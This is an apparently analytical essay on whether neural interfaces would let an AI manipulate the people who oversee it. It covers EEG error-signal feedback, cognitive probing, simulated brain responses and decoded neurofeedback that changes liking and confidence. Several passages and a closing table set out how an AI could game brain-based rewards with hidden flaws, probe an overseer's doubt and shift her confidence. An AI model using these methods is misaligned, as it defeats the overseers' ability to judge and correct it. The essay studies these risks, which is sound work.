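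The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher figure. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and giving a verdict is a conscious task.

Suppose a rater reads an AI's answer for one minute at 250 words a minute, then clicks yes or no. At six characters per word, counting the space, she reads 1,500 characters, or about 1,500 bits at one bit per character. Her verdict carries at most one bit. The AI can therefore already use 1,500 bits to influence a one-bit verdict, and a link ten times as fast would raise that to 15,000. The hard part for the AI is knowing which of the many possible texts would change this rater's no to a yes, and being able to send a longer text does not solve that problem.

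This can be reconciled with the finding that AI persuades by volume, because the human debaters wrote at only 34 words a minute, far slower than people read, whereas the AI's replies appeared at once. A screen can already deliver text as fast as the overseer can read it. A neural link would increase the volume only if it let her understand more per second, and there is little reason to expect a large gain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that extra electrodes can bring real improvements, but that what a person can take in or express will not grow in proportion.

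So the number of bits does not limit an AI trying to change a verdict. A neural link would make a difference only if it changed the information the AI has about the overseer, bypassed some of her defences, or left less for others to inspect afterwards.

The first of these is possible even if her deliberate communication stays at 10 bits a second, because that figure doesn't measure how much a device can record. Jiang notes that recordings can reveal errors, shifts of attention and emotions a person has not reported, and he distinguishes reading such a state from having the person confirm it. As described earlier, an AI could use these reactions to learn which wording reduces an overseer's doubt.

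It is unclear how much such knowledge would help. In some of the warden experiment's scenarios, the chatbot received the person's scores on a personality questionnaire and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This information did not significantly improve its success in any scenario. The estimated effects ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, so the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. A questionnaire filled in beforehand also reveals much less than a person's reaction to each sentence as they read it.

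An AI would need write access to bypass the evaluator's defences, since stimulation gives her no sentence to reread or check. Stimulation would also leave less for others to examine. A warden can read a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues could fact-check one after it had ended. A log of the stimulation would give an auditor a list of currents and times, but the auditor would still need to work out how those currents affected her judgement.

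### Is text already enough?

One could argue that an AI able to manipulate people through text does not need access to their neurons. Text takes little effort to produce and reaches every evaluator at once. An implant requires surgery and a decoder fitted to one person, and people would watch it far more closely than a chat window. On this view, a neural link adds little danger, and worrying about it distracts from the existing problem of manipulation through text. The same argument also counts against links as a remedy, since an overseer whom an AI can mislead through text seems unlikely to become safer by giving it access to her brain. This last point is less certain, because a device that alerted her to her own reactions might help her notice when the AI was influencing her.

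Text can influence people strongly, but it does not give an AI complete control. About half of the people who began by opposing a position still did not support it after talking to the AI, and the chatbot with a hidden goal succeeded in only about 30% of decisions when a warden was watching. How much a neural link would add therefore depends on how well the overseer is protected, and the claim that text is enough becomes weaker as protection improves. If a link raised the chatbot's success rate without a warden from 65% to 70%, the change would be small. But if the same link also let the chatbot influence people in ways the warden could not see, its success rate with a warden might go from 30% back to 65% or more.

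An experiment could help to settle whether reading an overseer's neural signals gives an AI more influence than text alone. Overseers wearing the same kind of headset would judge work whose quality the researchers already knew, while an AI tried to get the bad work approved. In one group the AI would receive each overseer's decoded reactions as she read, and in the other it would receive someone else's recorded reactions without being told they weren't hers. In both groups it would also see her replies and how long she took over them, since it can get these through a screen anyway. If overseers approved more bad work when the AI received their own reactions, read access would have added something to text. The researchers would need nearly 400 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level. The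 persuasion experiments used far more conversations than that.

The experiment should also include a warden, since the hypothetical link above did most of its harm by bypassing one. It should last for weeks, because an overseer may work with the same AI every day, while the persuasion experiments measured the effect of short conversations. If the two groups approved bad work equally often, that would greatly strengthen the case that text is enough, but only for headsets. The question would remain open for implants, which can record in more detail, and for any device that stimulates the brain.

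## Using brain responses as a training signal: the Neural Value Alignment system

Researchers have already built systems that pass a person's decoded reactions to a machine so that it can correct itself. A recent example is Neural Value Alignment (NVA), from the Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia. Work on it began in June 2023, according to the KAIST laboratory's news page. The paper, by Xin Xu and colleagues, appeared online in IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics in August 2026, and KAIST announced the result on 11 September. If developers trained an AI on such signals, the person watching it would be a linked overseer, even if she didn't think of herself as rating anything.

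### Wrong goal or wrong method

NVA is meant to resolve an ambiguity in human behaviour. A person who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and a thirsty person may reach for a cup or a bottle, or ask for a drink. An AI that sees only the action cannot be sure of the goal. The team therefore looked for the brain's response to an AI's mistakes, and distinguished two kinds of prediction error.

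Reward prediction error (RPE) is the gap between how good an outcome is and how good the person expected it to be. State prediction error (SPE) measures how unexpected a new situation is, whether it is good or bad. Learning theory commonly writes them as

RPE = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

SPE = 1 − P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the old situation, s′ the new one, a the action that led to it and r the reward received. V is the total future reward the person expects from a situation, γ discounts later rewards, and P is the probability she assigned to reaching s′. *Neural Correlates of Reinforcement Learning* describes both errors as possible teaching signals and notes that RPE appears in EEG as a waveform called the feedback-related negativity.

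KAIST uses an RPE as the sign that an AI has misunderstood the person's goal, and an SPE as the sign that it has the right goal but is pursuing it in an unexpected way. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for water. If the assistant brings coffee, the result is an RPE. If it walks to the kitchen tap when there is a bottle on the table, the result is an SPE. As a numerical illustration, if the person was certain of getting water and valued water at 1 and coffee at 0.2, the coffee would produce an RPE of −0.8. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the assistant would go to the tap, seeing it do so would produce an SPE of 0.9, while the RPE would stay near zero because the water is still coming.

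To evoke these responses, the team had people watch an AI perform tasks while their EEG was recorded. Their brain activity differed depending on whether the AI had the wrong goal or the wrong method, with a third pattern when both were wrong. The team trained a deep-learning decoder to recognise these patterns. When the decoder detects an SPE, the AI keeps the goal and changes its method. When it detects an RPE, the AI searches again for what the person wanted.

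The AI should use a decoder's report to update its estimate of what a person wants, but it shouldn't treat the report as certain. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants water and a 40% chance that she wants coffee, so it sets off to fetch water. The decoder then signals that the AI has the wrong goal. It gives this signal 70% of the time when the goal is wrong and 30% of the time when the goal is right. The probability that she wants water falls to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 39%. A second such signal would lower it to 22% if the decoder's errors were independent.

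In simulated feedback loops, the NVA method adapted faster than existing methods when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the neural feedback was missing. It also did better with both signals than with either one alone or with observed behaviour alone. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, the decoding accuracy or a description of the tasks, so it is hard to judge from these simulations how well the system would work with a live person's noisy EEG.

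김 (2026), in *뇌 신호 이해부터 장기 기억까지"…MS, 사람과 협업하는 AI 생태계 제시*, reports on a Microsoft event in Seoul where a researcher described the collaborators' joint study of how 26 people differ in their thinking strategies. The article does not identify this study as the NVA experiment. The researcher also said that a model trained on a large body of EEG data had improved average recognition performance by 5.4 percentage points, and that earbud-like devices might one day measure brain signals for everyday services. With such a device, an overseer might wear the sensor all day.

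### Error signals and the cursor nobody knew they were steering

NVA builds on two decades of work on error-related potentials, which are changes in EEG that occur within a fraction of a second of a person perceiving an error, whether their own or a machine's. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) cites a 2003 demonstration that real-time EEG monitoring could correct people's response errors and improve the joint performance of person and machine. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that several groups used EEG reward and error signals to guide robots' learning from 2010 onwards.

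A decoder needs examples of the response, so researchers have to produce mistakes at known moments. In one task in *Error-related Potential Variability* (2023), people watched a blue square move towards a green one, with a 20% chance that it would move the wrong way. In another, they watched an agent avoid obstacles. The researchers chose an agent that was only partly trained so that it would make frequent errors. Anyone paying attention could easily see most of these mistakes. A decoder fitted to them learns how a person's brain responds to obvious errors, which may be a poor guide to how it responds to subtle ones.

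Error-related potentials appeal to robot researchers because they are automatic and involuntary, and a robot can use them without interrupting its task. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that earlier systems often treated them as a simple alarm. When the decoder was confident of an error, the system corrected the robot or relabelled what it had just done as bad. A newer approach uses the decoder's estimated probability of an error, p, as part of the reward. In outline:

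total reward = task reward − w × p

The weight w determines how much the brain signal counts. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried several weights on a robot arm. Its success rate was 0.22 without the brain signal, 0.37 with a weight of 0.3, and 0.14 with a weight of 0.5. The results varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that neural feedback can improve performance at a moderate weight and reduce it when the weight is too high.

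In 2016 the neuroscientist Thorsten Zander and colleagues showed that people can guide a machine without knowing it. Participants watched a cursor jump around a grid containing a target. A decoder used their EEG to estimate whether each jump matched their expectations, and the program then made jumps in favourable directions more likely. The cursor reached the target sooner than it would have at random, although nobody had told the participants that they were influencing it. Their responses were stronger the further a jump departed from the expected direction.

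Control without effort could be very valuable for patients who cannot move, but an overseer whose brain responses were read in the same way could not correct a verdict she did not know she had given.

### Zander's case for passive interfaces

Zander coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" and co-founded the company Zander Labs. In a 2026 interview with Existential Hope, he called his group's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". He argues that continuous neural feedback could greatly improve on human ratings as a way to train AI.

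Gherman and Zander (2025) argue in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* that brain responses could give developers more specific feedback than ratings do. People usually rate a chatbot's answer after it is finished and rarely explain what was wrong with it, so developers cannot tell which sentence caused a low rating. A reader's brain may respond to a mistake at the word where it occurs. If a decoder could detect that response, a long answer would yield many pieces of feedback, each tied to a particular place in the text.

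Gherman and Zander's experiment shows that the technology still needs a lot of work. They analysed EEG from 13 people who read statements one word at a time, some of them factually wrong and others morally charged. Their decoder detected the response to factual errors with an average accuracy of 66%. Using 600 milliseconds of data, it distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy. But it could not tell whether readers agreed or disagreed with a moral statement, which they could have reported by pressing a button. It failed even though the participants had been selected for their similar views on racism, gender equality and related topics to make the difference clearer.

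An accuracy of 66% also yields very little information per reaction. If true and false statements are equally common and the decoder is equally reliable on both, each decoded reaction carries at most about 0.08 bits, while an accurate yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Reaching 95% accuracy would take a majority vote of about 25 such readers, and that number would be enough only if their errors were independent. These figures are based on recordings made during a controlled reading task and analysed afterwards. Gherman and Zander call the work preliminary and say it is unclear whether decoders will be reliable in realistic conversations with a chatbot.

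So the evidence does not yet support Zander's claim, and he has a commercial interest in it. A deeper problem is that more accurate decoding would give an AI a clearer target to optimise. Zander himself warns that social networks could exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and he doubts that regulation alone would prevent it. A chatbot trained on its readers' reactions would have the same kind of information as those networks. Whether it served its readers or manipulated them would depend on what its developers rewarded.

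### What an optimiser learns from an error signal

Developers who reward an AI for avoiding error responses in people's brains hope that it will make fewer errors, but it can also earn the reward by making errors that people do not notice. Suppose a task is so hard for the AI that every answer contains a flaw. Visible flaws evoke the error response 80% of the time, and hidden flaws 20% of the time. The AI produces 1,000 answers, half with visible flaws and half with hidden ones. The developers discard the 500 answers that evoke a response and train the AI to produce more like the rest, 400 of which have hidden flaws.

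Of the 500 answers that remain, 100 have visible flaws and 400 have hidden ones. If the AI reproduces this mix, 80% of its answers will have hidden flaws. Each further round multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible flaws by four, so the share of answers with hidden flaws rises to 94% and then to 98.5%. Over the same rounds, the proportion of answers that evoke an error response falls from 50% to 21%. Every answer is still flawed, but anyone who judged progress by the brain signal would think the AI had improved a great deal.

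The outcome is better if the AI can sometimes do the task properly. Suppose one-third of its answers are sound, one-third have visible flaws and one-third have hidden flaws, and that sound answers trigger a false alarm 10% of the time. After three rounds, sound answers make up 58% of the output and visible flaws have almost vanished, but hidden flaws have risen from 33% to 41%. Hidden flaws pass 80% of the time, compared with 90% for sound answers, so their share takes six rounds to fall back to 33%. Training on the signal eventually favours sound answers in this example, but it removes visible flaws long before hidden ones.

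The same thing would happen with a reject button if raters pressed it for 80% of visible flaws and 20% of hidden ones. Ratings and neural signals both depend on what a person notices, and Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more of an AI's mistakes after its training. The two differ in what an overseer can do before her reaction is used as feedback.

Suppose a rater can check the AI's work, and ten minutes of running a program raises the share of hidden flaws she catches from 20% to 60%. Hidden flaws then pass 40% of the time and visible ones 20%, so the ratio of hidden to visible flaws doubles with each round instead of quadrupling. Her brain's error response in the first second comes too early to benefit from that check. Researchers could keep recording until she finished, to include her response when she found the flaw. But the decoder would then have to separate her reactions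 to the AI's answer from ten minutes of other reactions, such as those to her own typing mistakes or a noise in the corridor.

She also cannot withhold the response. When ratings are deliberate, an overseer who suspects that an AI is manipulating her reactions can refuse to rate it, ask for help or adopt a rule of rejecting anything she cannot verify. If her first reaction is the verdict, she can abstain only by taking off the headset. BCI researchers call a related difficulty, in which a device treats a passing reaction as a command, the Midas touch problem. Long's proposal to use decoded reactions as an approval signal would face this problem too.

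An error response reflects a violated expectation, so even a perfect decoder would sometimes give the wrong training signal. If an overseer holds a false belief, she can show the response to a true statement and not to a comforting falsehood. An AI trained to minimise her surprise would learn to tell her what she already thinks. This would be most damaging where the AI has knowledge she lacks, since its most useful answers would often be ones she did not expect.

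The AI can also reduce the error by changing the expectation. If a robot that is bad at fetching bottles said beforehand that it usually goes to the tap, the trip would no longer surprise anyone. The same applies to goals. According to Padilla, the neuroscientists Cavanagh and Holroyd interpret one EEG response to feedback, the reward positivity, as a signal of goal prediction error. If so, the response depends on what the person is trying to achieve, and an AI could get a better one by persuading her to want something else. If it talked her into wanting coffee, bringing coffee would no longer be a mistake. Explaining a plan is polite, and a person may welcome a suggestion, but if an AI chooses its explanations for their effect on the signal, her judgment no longer depends only on the facts.

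### Training on predicted reactions

The optimiser may not need a person in a headset, because a model can predict the brain response instead. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, researchers recorded EEG from 20 people in a driving simulator when their surroundings suddenly changed. They then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the brain response from the visual scene, and included the prediction in the reward for a self-driving system, so the recorded reactions could guide training on scenes that none of the participants had seen. The system avoided collisions better as a result.

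The technique has the same weakness as the reward models that developers fit to ratings, since an AI may find scenes or answers for which the prediction is wrong. It also removes the limit on speed, because a program that predicts a person's reactions can assess as many items as its owner has the computing power to process.

Similar tools now exist for language. Concept2Brain, an openly available AI, takes photographs or written text and generates artificial EEG responses that resemble real recordings, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*. An AI with such a program could compare thousands of ways to present a flawed answer before an overseer saw any of them. If the chosen version fooled only the simulation, her real reactions would expose the error. If it also fooled her, she would see only that version and have little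 chance of noticing that the AI had searched for it. Nobody appears to have tested how well a presentation chosen this way would work on a real evaluator.

### Cognitive probing

An AI can learn more from brain responses if it chooses which responses to provoke. Krol, Haselager and Zander called this cognitive probing in 2020. A system makes a change, such as moving a cursor or altering a display, to elicit an informative brain response. It uses that response to build a model of the person, and can then probe again. The 2016 cursor experiment is an example, since each cursor movement also tested what the participant expected.

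Probing can help the person. An assistant unsure whether she wants water or coffee might turn slightly towards the coffee machine and watch for an error response instead of asking. But probing could also reveal things she has never agreed to disclose. A chatbot could mention a political party, a disease or a former employer in passing and record her reaction. She could not protect herself by refusing to answer, because the chatbot would not have asked her anything.

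An AI under evaluation could use the same method to learn what makes an overseer doubt it, and then to control that doubt. It might describe the same risk as "unlikely" in one report and "rare" in the next, and keep whichever word produced the weaker response in her. It could do this without saying anything false.

Probing becomes manipulation when it breaks the condition for independence. An AI breaks this condition if it probes an overseer to find out which wording gets the verdict it favours, even if every statement it makes is true, but not if it probes to find out which explanation she understands. Secrecy makes the manipulation worse, but telling her about the probes would not be enough to restore her independence, because she could know that the AI is measuring her doubt and still not know which sentences it has adjusted.

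Noise currently limits this kind of search. Suppose one wording makes an overseer doubt an answer 50% of the time and another 30% of the time. With error-free reports of her doubt, the AI would need about 90 trials of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With a decoder that is right 66% of the time, it would need about 950. The extra trials would cut the headset's assumed speed advantage over typed ratings from 30 times to about three. A better decoder would restore the advantage, which would help both patients and manipulators.

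### Errors that a rating would miss

Supporters of neural feedback can reply that ordinary ratings also have serious faults. A tired rater may notice a mistake and approve the answer anyway, and a dishonest one may click through without reading. People also give ratings to please an employer or to agree with other raters. An involuntary brain response is harder to fake, and it may register a problem that the rater has not put into words. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that brain signals could reveal the processes behind people's values, while ratings record only the resulting preferences.

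There is some evidence that the brain can respond to errors a person does not notice. In a 2001 experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, participants had to look away from a target but sometimes glanced at it by mistake. An early EEG error signal followed these glances whether or not the participants noticed them, while a later signal was much stronger for the mistakes they did notice. But because these were the participants' own eye movements, their brains had information about the intended movement. An overseer has no comparable information about a hidden flaw in an AI's program.

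The reply is strongest if overseers use the signal to supplement their ratings. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 answers, each with a hidden flaw. Her brain produces an error response to 20 of them, but she approves half of those 20 anyway. A message asking her to look again could prevent up to ten mistakes. She would still make the final decision and could dismiss a false alarm. This benefit would shrink if developers also trained the AI to avoid triggering the alarms, because the remaining flaws would tend to be ones that evoke no error response.

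A signal that helps on average can still make particular decisions worse. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) measures this for each decision i, as the loss of the existing system's prediction minus the loss of a prediction that also uses EEG:

gainᵢ = loss(without EEG)ᵢ − loss(with EEG)ᵢ

A positive value means that EEG improved the decision, and a negative one means that EEG made it worse. The researchers also compare the result with predictions made from mismatched EEG, to check whether an improvement came from the person's response to that case. Both measures would be useful in oversight, where a small average gain could hide harm in the few decisions that matter most. Calculating them requires cases whose correct answers are already known. These would have to include flaws that people rarely notice, because almost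 any error decoder would do well on obvious errors such as squares moving the wrong way.

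## Changing preferences and confidence without stimulation: decoded neurofeedback

niplav's view that a read-only link raises no concern about takeover seems reasonable, because a device that only records cannot send anything into the brain. But a person can learn from what a screen shows her about her own recordings, and what she learns can change her judgement. In experiments on decoded neurofeedback, researchers changed how much people liked a face and how sure they were of an answer. They did it with a brain scanner, a disc on a screen and small payments.

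### How decoded neurofeedback works

The technique usually uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner measures the brain in voxels, blocks about three millimetres across. In older kinds of fMRI neurofeedback, people see the overall activity of a brain region and try to raise or lower it. Decoded neurofeedback targets a pattern across many voxels, in which some are more active than usual and others less. *Neurofeedback interventions for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders*, a 2026 review, divides the procedure into two steps: building a decoder, and then using it in a feedback loop.

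To build the decoder, researchers scan a person while she reports the mental state they are interested in, such as how much she likes each of a series of faces. A program then finds a weight for each voxel so that the weighted activity predicts her reports:

R = b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Here R is the predicted rating, b is her average rating, and each A is the activity of one voxel and w its weight.

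In the feedback loop, she lies in the scanner and tries to make a disc as large as possible with her mind, without being told how. The program applies the formula to her current brain activity, and the disc grows as the activity gets closer to a target the researchers have chosen. Larger discs earn her more money. She repeats this hundreds of times over several days.

Brain activity varies from trial to trial, so some patterns score well by chance. The payment may make those patterns more likely to recur, much as a reward does in AI training. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* calls this explanation plausible but says the underlying mechanism remains elusive.

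### Moving people's liking for faces

In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues used the method to change how much people liked particular faces. Each participant first rated 400 faces from one to ten. The researchers picked 30 that the participant had rated as neutral, 15 for the training and 15 for comparison. They then scanned the participant's brain during ratings of 240 faces and built a decoder from about 220 voxels in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain.

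On each training trial, one of the 15 faces appeared for half a second. The participant then had six seconds to influence her brain activity, and saw the disc six seconds after that. For 12 people, the size of the disc was proportional to the predicted rating R. For another 12 it was proportional to 11 − R, so they earned more when their brain activity resembled the pattern for faces they disliked. Both groups received the same instructions. Each person completed about 490 trials in three hours of scanning spread over three days, and saw each face about 32 times.

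Twenty minutes after the last session, the participants rated the faces again. Their liking for the training faces had risen in one group and fallen in the other, as the researchers intended. The published test statistics imply an average rise of 1.4 standard deviations and an average fall of 1.0, using the standard deviation of the changes within each group. The change was therefore consistent across people, but its size in points on the ten-point scale can't be determined from these figures. Ratings of the comparison faces did not change significantly, nor did the ratings of six control participants, who saw the same faces outside the scanner with a different task and discs of random size.

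People whose brain patterns moved further during training also changed their ratings more. The correlation was 0.78, or 0.57 after the researchers removed the difference between the groups. The bonus probably doesn't explain the changes in ratings, because the two groups earned about the same amount and their ratings moved in opposite directions.

In interviews afterwards, none of the trained participants showed any understanding of what the disc had measured. Even after the researchers explained how it worked and asked them to guess which group they had been in, their guesses were no better than chance.

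The design resembles the test of independence described earlier, in which two versions of a system with opposite aims present the same work to an overseer. Here the faces were equally neutral and the instructions identical, but people's ratings came to depend on the computer's target. People lost some of their independence without any stimulation, and they couldn't tell which way the computer had shifted their ratings.

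### Changing confidence but not accuracy

*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) targeted people's confidence in their own judgements. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, decided whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 4 (totally sure). The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 75% of the time. They then built decoders to distinguish high confidence from low using activity in four regions at the front and side of the brain.

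Ten people then completed two blocks of training at least a week apart, one targeting high confidence and the other low. Half started with the high-confidence block. Each block lasted two days and contained about 320 trials. During each trial they also saw dots moving at random, which may have linked the brain pattern to the sight of moving dots.

In the first week, training for high confidence raised people's ratings by an estimated 0.37 points, which Cortese and colleagues describe as a change of about 20%. Training for low confidence lowered them about a third as much. The researchers estimate that 83% of the first week's effect remained a week later. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of the 20 blocks, while accuracy on the dot task did not change.

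The increase was statistically significant for wrong answers but not for right ones. The difference between the two was not itself significant (p = 0.07), so this doesn't establish that the training affects wrong answers more. But after the high-confidence training, people's confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right, as one would expect if they had started to feel more certain of their mistakes.

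Participants said they had tried to enlarge the disc by counting, concentrating on it or thinking about food. Two to five months later, the researchers asked them which training they had received first. Five answered correctly and four incorrectly, and the researchers could not reach the tenth. Some may have forgotten by then a suspicion they had at the time. *Neurofeedback*, a 2024 paper on the technique's potential for abuse, cites the experiment as evidence of how precise the technique can be, since confidence and ability are usually correlated.

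### Confidence as a weight on a verdict

Organisations often use an overseer's confidence as well as her verdict. Suppose three overseers judge whether an action is safe. Two say it is unsafe and are each 70% sure, while the third says it is safe and is 80% sure. If safe and unsafe were equally likely to begin with, the overseers err independently and their confidence is accurate, the odds that the action is unsafe are

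(7/3 × 7/3) / 4 = 1.36 to 1

which is a probability of 58%. If something raises the third overseer's confidence from 80% to 90%, the 4 in the formula becomes 9 and the probability falls to 38%. The panel now approves the action, although no one has changed her verdict.

Confidence can also determine which decisions are reviewed. Suppose an overseer makes 200 decisions and 50 are wrong. If she marks 30 of her mistakes as uncertain, a colleague reviews those and the other 20 go unreviewed. If she became surer of her mistakes and marked only 20, 30 would go unreviewed. An auditor who tested her on cases with known answers would still find her right 75% of the time. To notice the change, the auditor would have to compare her confidence on right and wrong answers before and after she started working with the AI.

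An AI that wanted approval could therefore benefit from a method that changes only confidence. It could leave an overseer's verdicts unchanged but make her more confident in the ones that suited it. Cortese and colleagues did not show that confidence can be changed this selectively. They changed it on one visual task and did not test whether the effect carried over to other tasks.

### An attempt to change how people understood a story

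The experiment that came closest to targeting a considered judgement mostly failed. In *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative*, Mennen, Nastase and colleagues (2022) played 20 people a 12-minute version of a short story by J. D. Salinger. In the story, a man telephones a friend late at night because his wife has not come home, and the friend is in bed with a woman. The story leaves unclear whether she is the missing wife or the friend's girlfriend.

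Each listener was randomly assigned one of these interpretations, and neither the listener nor the experimenters knew which. Participants heard the story four times, and at seven points in it they earned money if their brain activity matched the assigned interpretation. Unlike the people in the two 2016 experiments, they knew about both interpretations and were told to let the feedback guide them.

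Afterwards, the two groups gave similar answers to questions about what had happened in the story, but the feedback slightly affected their sympathies. People assigned to the cheating interpretation felt relatively more empathy for the husband than for the friend. The better the decoder worked for someone, the more likely they were to adopt the assigned interpretation (r = 0.56). This may be because they received more accurate feedback, or because they were better at switching between interpretations, which would also have made their brain activity easier to decode.

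This result is weak evidence that the method cannot change interpretations, because participants received at most 28 scores, compared with about 490 in the face experiment, and the decoder was built from other people's scans. But it is a reason not to assume that the face result extends to complex judgements. Even people who were trying to follow the feedback did not, on average, end up with the interpretation it rewarded.

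### How strong the evidence is

The samples are very small. In a group of 12, an average change has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. A study of that size will therefore detect an effect only if its estimate is at least that large, so the published effects may be overestimates. Cortese and colleagues also started with 18 people, and some of those who dropped out did so because the decoder did not work well enough on them. An AI using this method might have little influence on an overseer whose brain activity was hard to decode.

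The evidence that training can lower confidence is weaker than the evidence that training can raise it. Training had less effect in the second week, so the researchers multiplied the second-week changes by about 2.6 to make them comparable with the first. Even after this adjustment, the fall in confidence was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.047), whereas the rise was clear (p = 0.0009).

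Expectations can also produce apparent effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, a 2025 review of nine randomised trials for post-traumatic stress disorder, found the largest effects in the three trials that least followed a checklist for good reporting. Those trials used EEG and compared the training with a passive control group, whose members had less reason to expect an improvement. Expectations are less likely to explain the results of the face experiment, because a general expectation of change would not make one group like the faces more and the other like them less. The confidence experiment also trained people in opposite directions, but the experimenter knew each person's target and could have influenced them unintentionally.

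Independent replication is scarce. Both 2016 experiments took place at the same Japanese institute, and their papers share an author. *The DecNef collection* brings together five studies with just over 60 participants in total, and notes that only a few research groups have managed to run such experiments. It lists the 2016 confidence paper and a 2017 paper under one study, so the later paper is not an independent replication. In *DecNefLab*, Olza, Santana and Soto (2025), who built a simulator for studying the method, say that differences in how well people learn and indirect measures of what they have learned still hold back progress.

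*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) has since tested the method more rigorously, as a treatment for phobias. Participants were afraid of at least two kinds of animal. A computer chose one phobia to treat and another for comparison, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. After training, the response of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, fell for the treated phobia but not for the other. The pandemic cut the sample from a planned 30 people to 18. The researchers had predicted that participants' ratings of their own fear would stay the same, as they had in an earlier study. An AI would need to influence what an overseer reports, and a change in brain activity does not always change what a person reports.

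In the phobia trial, researchers built the decoder without showing participants the animals they feared. 22 people without phobias viewed pictures of the animals, and a program matched their brain patterns to each participant's using other pictures that everyone had seen. So an AI might not need an overseer to report the target state herself if it could obtain recordings from other people and enough data to match them to hers.

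The cost of fMRI is currently a strong protection, since nobody reviews an AI's work from inside a scanner, but that may change. *Improving interference control without conflict exposure* (2025) describes decoded neurofeedback intended to help people ignore conflicting information. It used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. The 48 medical students who took part received either real training or a sham version that used a different decoder, and neither they nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. Spectroscopy equipment could fit at a desk, but it cannot measure deep brain regions or record patterns as fine as those in the face experiment.

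### Images and sentences designed to change brain activity

An AI could also influence brain activity by choosing what a person sees or reads. Researchers first record responses to many images or sentences and fit a model f that predicts the response to a new one. They then search for an item x that the model expects to produce the response they want. To excite one group of neurons while keeping others quiet, for example, they could choose x to maximise

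f_target(x) − λ f_others(x)

where λ sets how much importance they give to keeping the others quiet. The person needs no instructions and no reward, and doesn't have to learn anything.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in monkeys in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They recorded from electrodes in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, and used an artificial neural network to predict how each recording site would respond to an image. They then used the network to generate images, many of which looked like abstract textures, that pushed activity at chosen sites above the levels natural images had produced. They also had some success in activating one site while keeping activity low at others nearby.

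Two 2025 papers continue this work. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* concerns changes to natural images that alter activity in higher visual areas, and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* applies the search to voxels instead of single recording sites. Altered natural images matter more for oversight than abstract textures because an overseer would question a chart that had turned into an abstract texture but might not notice a slight change to its shading.

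Tuckute and colleagues applied the same idea to language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They scanned people reading varied sentences, then fitted a model that used a language model's internal activity to predict how strongly each sentence would engage the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. They used this model to select new sentences predicted to produce especially strong or weak responses. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose scans hadn't been used to fit the model. If that holds more widely, an AI could use this method on an overseer without a neural interface, using a model fitted to recordings from overseers who have one.

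A language model is well suited to making such predictions. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (2026) describes how a model's internal activity as it processes a text can predict the brain activity of a person who hears or reads the same text. Larger models do this better. An AI under evaluation may therefore already contain much of what the method requires, although someone would still have to fit its internal activity to brain recordings.

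But a sentence can strongly engage the language network without convincing anyone. Tuckute and colleagues found that the strength of the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed the sentence was. Likewise, the researchers who showed images to monkeys were trying to change activity in a visual area, not to change a decision. To influence a verdict in this way, an AI would need a model of brain activity that affects verdicts, such as the confidence patterns that Cortese and colleagues decoded, and wording or images that could produce that activity.

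### What an AI would need

An evaluation session with a linked overseer would already supply most of the requirements for both methods.

| Requirement | Decoded neurofeedback | Designed images or sentences | Evaluation session with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access | On every trial | To fit the model, possibly with other people's recordings | Present if the AI receives the signals or a score based on them |
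| Examples of the target state | To build the decoder | To fit the model | Her verdicts and confidence ratings could serve |
| Control of what she sees | The feedback, and the item she should come to judge differently | The image or sentence itself | The AI writes the answers she reads |
| Many trials | About 320 to 490 in the 2016 experiments | Many to fit the model, then perhaps one | Hundreds within a few days |
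| A reward for her | Money | None | No payment for brain patterns, but the AI could supply other rewards |

At the rate of 120 answers an hour assumed earlier, an overseer would complete 490 trials in about four hours.

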